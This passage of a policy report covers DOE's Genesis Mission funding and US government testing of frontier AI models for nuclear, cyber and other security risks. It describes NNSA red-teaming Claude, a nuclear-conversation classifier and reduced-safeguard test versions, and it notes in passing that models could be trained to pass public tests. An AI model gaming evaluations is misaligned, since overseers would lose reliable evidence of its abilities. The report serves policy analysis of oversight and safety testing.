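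The clearest new money for this work came before Genesis, from the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget law that Trump signed in July 2025. It gave DOE $150 million for civilian AI research and NNSA another $115 million. According to the Institute for Progress, most of the mission's other funding comes from DOE's regular budget, especially the Office of Science's, and from research funds within the laboratories. Congress gave the Office of Science $8.4 billion for 2026, up from about $8.2 billion.

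In December 2025, DOE announced $320 million in awards from these sources, mostly to national laboratories (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). In March 2026, it offered another $293 million for work on the challenges. Small teams could apply for $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months to test whether AI improves a particular piece of research. Larger teams could seek $6 million to $15 million over three years. Gil told Axios that the response was about two and a half times that of DOE's next largest call.

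DOE chose the first 278 projects on July 22. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. The largest project, on nuclear energy, is to receive $60 million over three years. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) explains that selection only opens negotiations, so DOE can still withdraw.

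In October, DOE added 12 large projects worth $159 million and six small ones. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) puts the first-year total at 297, one more than the sum of the two announcements. One new project is a digital model of a fusion machine, and another plans to enlarge a database of RNA structures fivefold. By then DOE had begun to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI", but the projects use specialized scientific models and agents, not machines that surpass people at everything.

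The "more than $5 billion" that the White House announced in July is much less of a windfall than it sounds. It consists of commitments by more than 15 agencies, and Congress had not passed a $5 billion appropriation for Genesis. AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the American Institute of Physics, gives some of the parts:

- **DOE:** more than $250 million for research awards.
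- **Defense Department:** more than $200 million from fiscal 2026 and $1.3 billion from fiscal 2027.
- **NASA:** an estimated $100 million or more over the next few years.

These total about $1.9 billion, and most of that depends on budgets for 2027 and later. Agencies can also count work they would have funded anyway.

For 2027, the White House requested $1.2 billion for a new DOE Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would support Genesis and build AI supercomputers. Both chambers of Congress rejected the request. In November, Senate appropriators proposed capping Genesis work across three DOE offices at about $467.8 million. DOE is running at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on December 11, 2026.

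### Does Genesis take money from other research?

Cho reported in *Science* in late 2025 that some scientists had feared from the start that DOE's reorganization would shrink the Office of Science, which also pays for particle accelerators and biofuels research, and leave it with whatever didn't fit the new priorities. One longtime observer told him, "We can't abandon the rest of science." Granted AI, a company that sells software for grant applicants, later argued that Genesis had no new appropriations and so had to displace other grants. That argument overlooks the $150 million that the 2025 budget law provided for civilian work, but that sum is less than half of what DOE awarded in December 2025 alone.

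In a November 2026 interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Gil rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis. His denial has some merit. Many of the challenges grew out of existing laboratory projects, so some money has probably stayed with the same teams under a new name. Several DOE offices also share the cost, and the larger awards are spread over three years.

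Still, the Office of Science's budget grew by about 2% in 2026, less than inflation. If its spending on AI grew much faster, other fields must have received less in real terms, unless their own projects qualified for Genesis awards. A proper test of this would compare grants in each field before and after the mission began, leaving out projects that DOE merely renamed.

The administration wants much larger cuts outside DOE. It asked Congress to reduce NSF's budget from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion in 2027. In *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official under Biden, welcomed the Genesis awards but told Liu (2026) that they couldn't replace NSF, which funded much of the research behind today's AI. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that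 Kratsios told Congress in July, on the day of the Genesis summit, that total federal research funding would fall in 2027.

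## Testing frontier models for national security risks

Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) required DOE to develop tools for testing AI for risks involving weapons, critical infrastructure and the energy supply. The tools and testbeds also had to be able to assess "near-term extrapolations" of AI, meaning models somewhat better than those of the day. The order allowed DOE to do this work only to guard against these threats.

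### Dividing the work in 2024

DOE and the Commerce Department split the testing in the summer of 2024. Under DOE's *Memorandum of Understanding* with Commerce, DOE leads all tests for nuclear and radiological threats, classified or not, before and after a model's release. Commerce leads unclassified tests for most other dangers, including cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. Both work on chemical and biological threats. Commerce negotiates with AI companies for access to their models on behalf of both departments. DOE offers time on its supercomputers and access to classified cloud testbeds for people with clearances.

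The agreement runs for five years, but it isn't legally binding and provides no money. Either side can leave with 30 days' notice.

In October 2024, National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) made much of this arrangement a presidential instruction. It directed the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, to lead voluntary unclassified tests of models before their release, except on nuclear risk, where DOE would lead. It also directed the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, to run classified tests of cyber capabilities.

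NNSA had 120 days to develop a way to test AI models rapidly for nuclear risks, including automated tests and a secure way to bring models into its facilities. Within 180 days it had to complete a first evaluation of a frontier model, no more than 30 days after receiving it. Testers had to try the model as delivered and, where appropriate, after extra training that might strengthen its dangerous abilities. NNSA's findings were due to the president within 270 days and then every year. DOE also had 270 days to start a pilot project offering facilities for classified chemical and biological tests.

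The earliest of these deadlines fell a month after Trump took office, so his administration inherited mostly instructions rather than completed work. NNSA already had some experience, as it had been testing the AI company Anthropic's Claude models since April 2024.

In November 2024 the AI Safety Institute set up the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) to coordinate the agencies. Its first members included DOE and ten of its laboratories, the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce continued after the change of administration. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, updated in May 2026, puts the taskforce's membership at more than ten agencies.

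### Why the nuclear tests need DOE

A company can grade a model's answers to many questions in biology, chemistry or computer security by hiring specialists or consulting published research. The important facts about designing a nuclear weapon, however, are Restricted Data, a category of secrets under the Atomic Energy Act, and DOE controls access to them. Some Defense Department staff may also see such data, but the weapons' designers work at NNSA's laboratories.

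The test results can be as sensitive as the questions. If NNSA told a company that its model had described a component correctly, NNSA would be confirming a secret. It therefore has to run the tests in secure facilities and then work out what useful information it can share with the developer. Anthropic said it asked NNSA to assess Claude because nuclear information is sensitive.

The July 2025 plan put CAISI in charge of national security testing. According to the text in AGORA, it argued that American models lead the world, so their dangers are a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon have. The plan dropped the explicit exception for nuclear risk but didn't cancel NSM-25. For almost a year, NNSA had both a presidential instruction to lead nuclear testing and a newer policy that treated it as one of the unnamed agencies helping CAISI.

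### The nuclear classifier and DOE's testbeds

NNSA's best-documented work from this period is a classifier, an AI system that sorts content into categories, as a spam filter does. NNSA developed it with Anthropic, which announced it on August 21, 2025. The classifier separates conversations that may be about building nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear power, medicine or policy.

NNSA staff first spent a year red-teaming Claude, or trying to get dangerous answers out of it. They used what they learned to write a list of warning signs that they could legally share with Anthropic. Anthropic built the classifier from the list and tested it on artificial conversations because it didn't want to give the government real user conversations. NNSA checked the labels, Anthropic made corrections, and they repeated the process. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning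 AI talk* reports more than 300 test prompts.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that about three-quarters of the prompts were harmful. If there were a little over 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and no false alarms on 80 prompts is still compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of about 3%. A rate that high would matter in practice because nearly all real conversations about nuclear topics are harmless.

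Anthropic found false alarms when it ran the classifier on a share of real Claude traffic. News from the Middle East had led many people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of their conversations. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running.

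Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes the partnership as more than a year old, so most of the work came before the plan. A classifier also can't measure a model's knowledge of weapons, which NSM-25 asked NNSA to assess. But it is a practical safeguard, and Anthropic offered to share the approach with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

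In April 2026, DOE's cybersecurity office and Lawrence Livermore opened a newer testbed, the Mjölnir AI Testbed, described in the U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026). Electric utilities and their suppliers can upload the models they use to plan or run the grid and test them against simulated attacks. The results show how likely a model is to behave unsafely or leak private data, and users can compare models before choosing one. This is close to what the plan meant by a testbed, although the plan also wanted testbeds for farming, transportation and healthcare. Mjölnir doesn't test whether a frontier model could help build a weapon.

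Oak Ridge's Center for AI Security Research works on similar problems and probably began doing so before the plan. GovCIO Media & Research's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure* describes two of the center's tools. Lantern lets researchers study attacks on AI models interactively, while Photon, which was still in development, would evaluate many models on supercomputers. The center's director, Edmon Begoli, said that such assessments can take people months, too long for an agency that wants to use a model within weeks. His partners include the Department of Homeland Security and two military research organizations.

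### Cyber testing moves to the NSA

In early May 2026, CAISI looked like the center of federal testing. It announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it had renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the plan. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards, so that refusals don't keep testers from seeing what a model can do. The agreements allow classified testing, and experts from other agencies can take part. NIST didn't say how many of the evaluations dealt with nuclear risks or involved DOE.

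A month later, the White House gave the most urgent part of this work to other agencies. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, after postponing it in May because he thought parts of it would get in the way of the US lead in AI. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and the order rules out mandatory licensing.

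NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consulting role. The order doesn't name DOE, though the lead agencies can bring in others "as appropriate". For nuclear risk, the definition of a covered model matters more than the list of agencies, because a model with extensive knowledge of nuclear weapons but mediocre hacking ability wouldn't be covered.

On June 5, Trump signed a second document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 and gives DOE several tasks.

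| Task | DOE's role | Due in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan access to advanced computing for national security agencies, including an AI test range | Coordinates with White House leads | September 3 |
| Help companies protect advanced AI from theft, including distillation, where a rival trains a model on another model's answers | Shares with Defense, the director of national intelligence and the NSA | October 3 |
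| Start exchanges of data and AI models between agencies | Shares with the same three | October 3 |
| Write a strategy for managing AI risks, with basic security rules | Coordinates with the same three, who lead | October 3 |
| Begin setting up a reserve of outside AI experts | Gives advice | October 3 |
| Apply AI to national security through the Genesis Mission | Leads | No date |

The public text of NSPM-11 does not include NSM-25's instruction to test frontier models for nuclear and radiological risks. It calls for standard testing methods, to be written by the Defense Department, the NSA and the director of national intelligence, but these concern whether AI systems work reliably for the government. NSM-25 also required testing whether a model could help someone else build a weapon.

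NNSA may well still be testing frontier models for national security risks. Under NSPM-11, a classified annex was due within 90 days, and it could require the testing. The memorandum doesn't mention DOE's 2024 agreement with Commerce. But Order 14110 and NSM-25, the two public instructions that required DOE to do this work, are no longer in force, so Congress and outside experts can't easily tell whether anyone has to do it.

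NSPM-11 also touches on three smaller tasks that the plan gave DOE. The reserve of experts and special pay for technical staff could help recruit AI researchers. The director of national intelligence now leads the collection and analysis of intelligence on foreign AI projects, and NSPM-11 doesn't mention DOE in this role, though the plan listed it as a partner. The closest thing in NSPM-11 to the plan's hackathon for academics is joint red-team exercises with companies.

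### The unpublished August framework

Order 14409 set August 1 as the deadline for the voluntary framework. Two days later, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* that the framework was ready. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House wouldn't disclose what the framework contained or when companies would start using it. In September, CBS News reported that it was still unpublished.

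After a meeting with AI companies at the White House on August 4, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the review exempts open models. This is a large gap because anyone can download such a model and remove its safeguards. However, the government doesn't need a company's permission to test a model that is already public. NSM-25 had directed DOE to prepare to bring open models into its facilities.

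*白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that more than ten companies attended the White House meeting and discussed whether they needed another one to settle the details. No single agency or official was in charge. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, called the system "soft compliance" because a company could hardly refuse once the White House saw a security risk in its model.

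Events in June support Ji's view. The Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request. Five Democratic senators later asked the White House what standards it was using to judge models.

CAISI became less visible. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report in June that the administration had told the center to stop publishing its findings on leading models. By November the center had no permanent leader and its staff were reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The center still worked with companies on tests. In October the AI company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark for chemistry risks, through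 a partnership with the center, which FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) calls CAISSI.

### Who should do the testing?

The best argument for voluntary testing led by CAISI is that companies already cooperate with CAISI. They hand over unreleased models with their safeguards removed, and they might be less open with an agency that could punish them. But they can also decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that voluntary testing under Order 14409 could leave gaps if major developers stay out or reviews are too short. It also notes that CAISI's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic didn't provide for public transparency.

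Classified testing by the NSA makes the most sense for models' ability to aid cyberattacks. NSA staff know a lot about breaking into real networks, and a public test could help attackers or let companies train their models to pass. The main problem is that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves nobody outside the process to catch mistakes.

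A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which Hawley introduced in September 2025, would make testing mandatory and create an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program in DOE to do it. DOE already has secure facilities, very large computers and the nuclear knowledge that other agencies lack. The Miami Herald's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* reports that Hawley supports Order 14409 but wants to "go farther".

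Trump's worry about slowing down American companies applies even more to a mandatory program than to the voluntary one he hesitated to approve. DOE would also have a conflict of interest, because it would be judging models from companies that supply computers and AI to the Genesis Mission. DOE's expertise is less of an advantage for cyberattacks, where the NSA has at least as much.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors to check the government's evaluation standards. These centers don't depend on AI companies for money, and they already have secure buildings and qualified staff. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

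The federation concedes that another step would take more time and resources, which is a problem because the whole review lasts at most 30 days. The centers would also be less independent of the government than of the companies, since they work under Defense Department contracts. None of the centers the federation gives as examples is a DOE laboratory.

For nuclear risk, these proposals differ less than they seem to, because people with access to NNSA's secrets have to grade the answers whichever agency is in charge. The choice of agency matters less than whether it has a clear duty to run the tests and enough staff to do so before a model is released.

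### AI companies inside weapons laboratories

Closer work with AI companies also creates risks for the laboratories. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, examines these risks in *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*. Los Alamos already runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer. The most sensitive weapons systems are on closed networks, but much of the work around them is not, including some AI training and data preparation. A spy who broke in to steal a company's model could also find clues about nuclear work.

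The analysis also warns that the United States might mistake an ordinary commercial theft for an attempt to scout its nuclear systems and respond much more harshly. This could deter some attackers, but it could also turn a minor intrusion into a crisis. The scenario is speculative, and CSIS doesn't cite a case where this happened.

Its concern about weak partners is better supported. Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, has used stolen access keys and cloud accounts to reach valuable data. If laboratories share data with many universities and companies, an attacker can target the least secure of them without touching NNSA's own systems. CSIS recommends strict identity checks for users of the American Science Cloud and keeping the most sensitive data inside the laboratories.

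Testing also requires NNSA to work closely with AI companies, because it can't examine an unreleased model thoroughly unless the company gives it access. Keeping a copy of the model in a government facility creates another copy to protect. Running the tests on closed systems reduces the security risk, but it also makes them slower and more expensive and leaves outsiders with little evidence beyond NNSA's own account.
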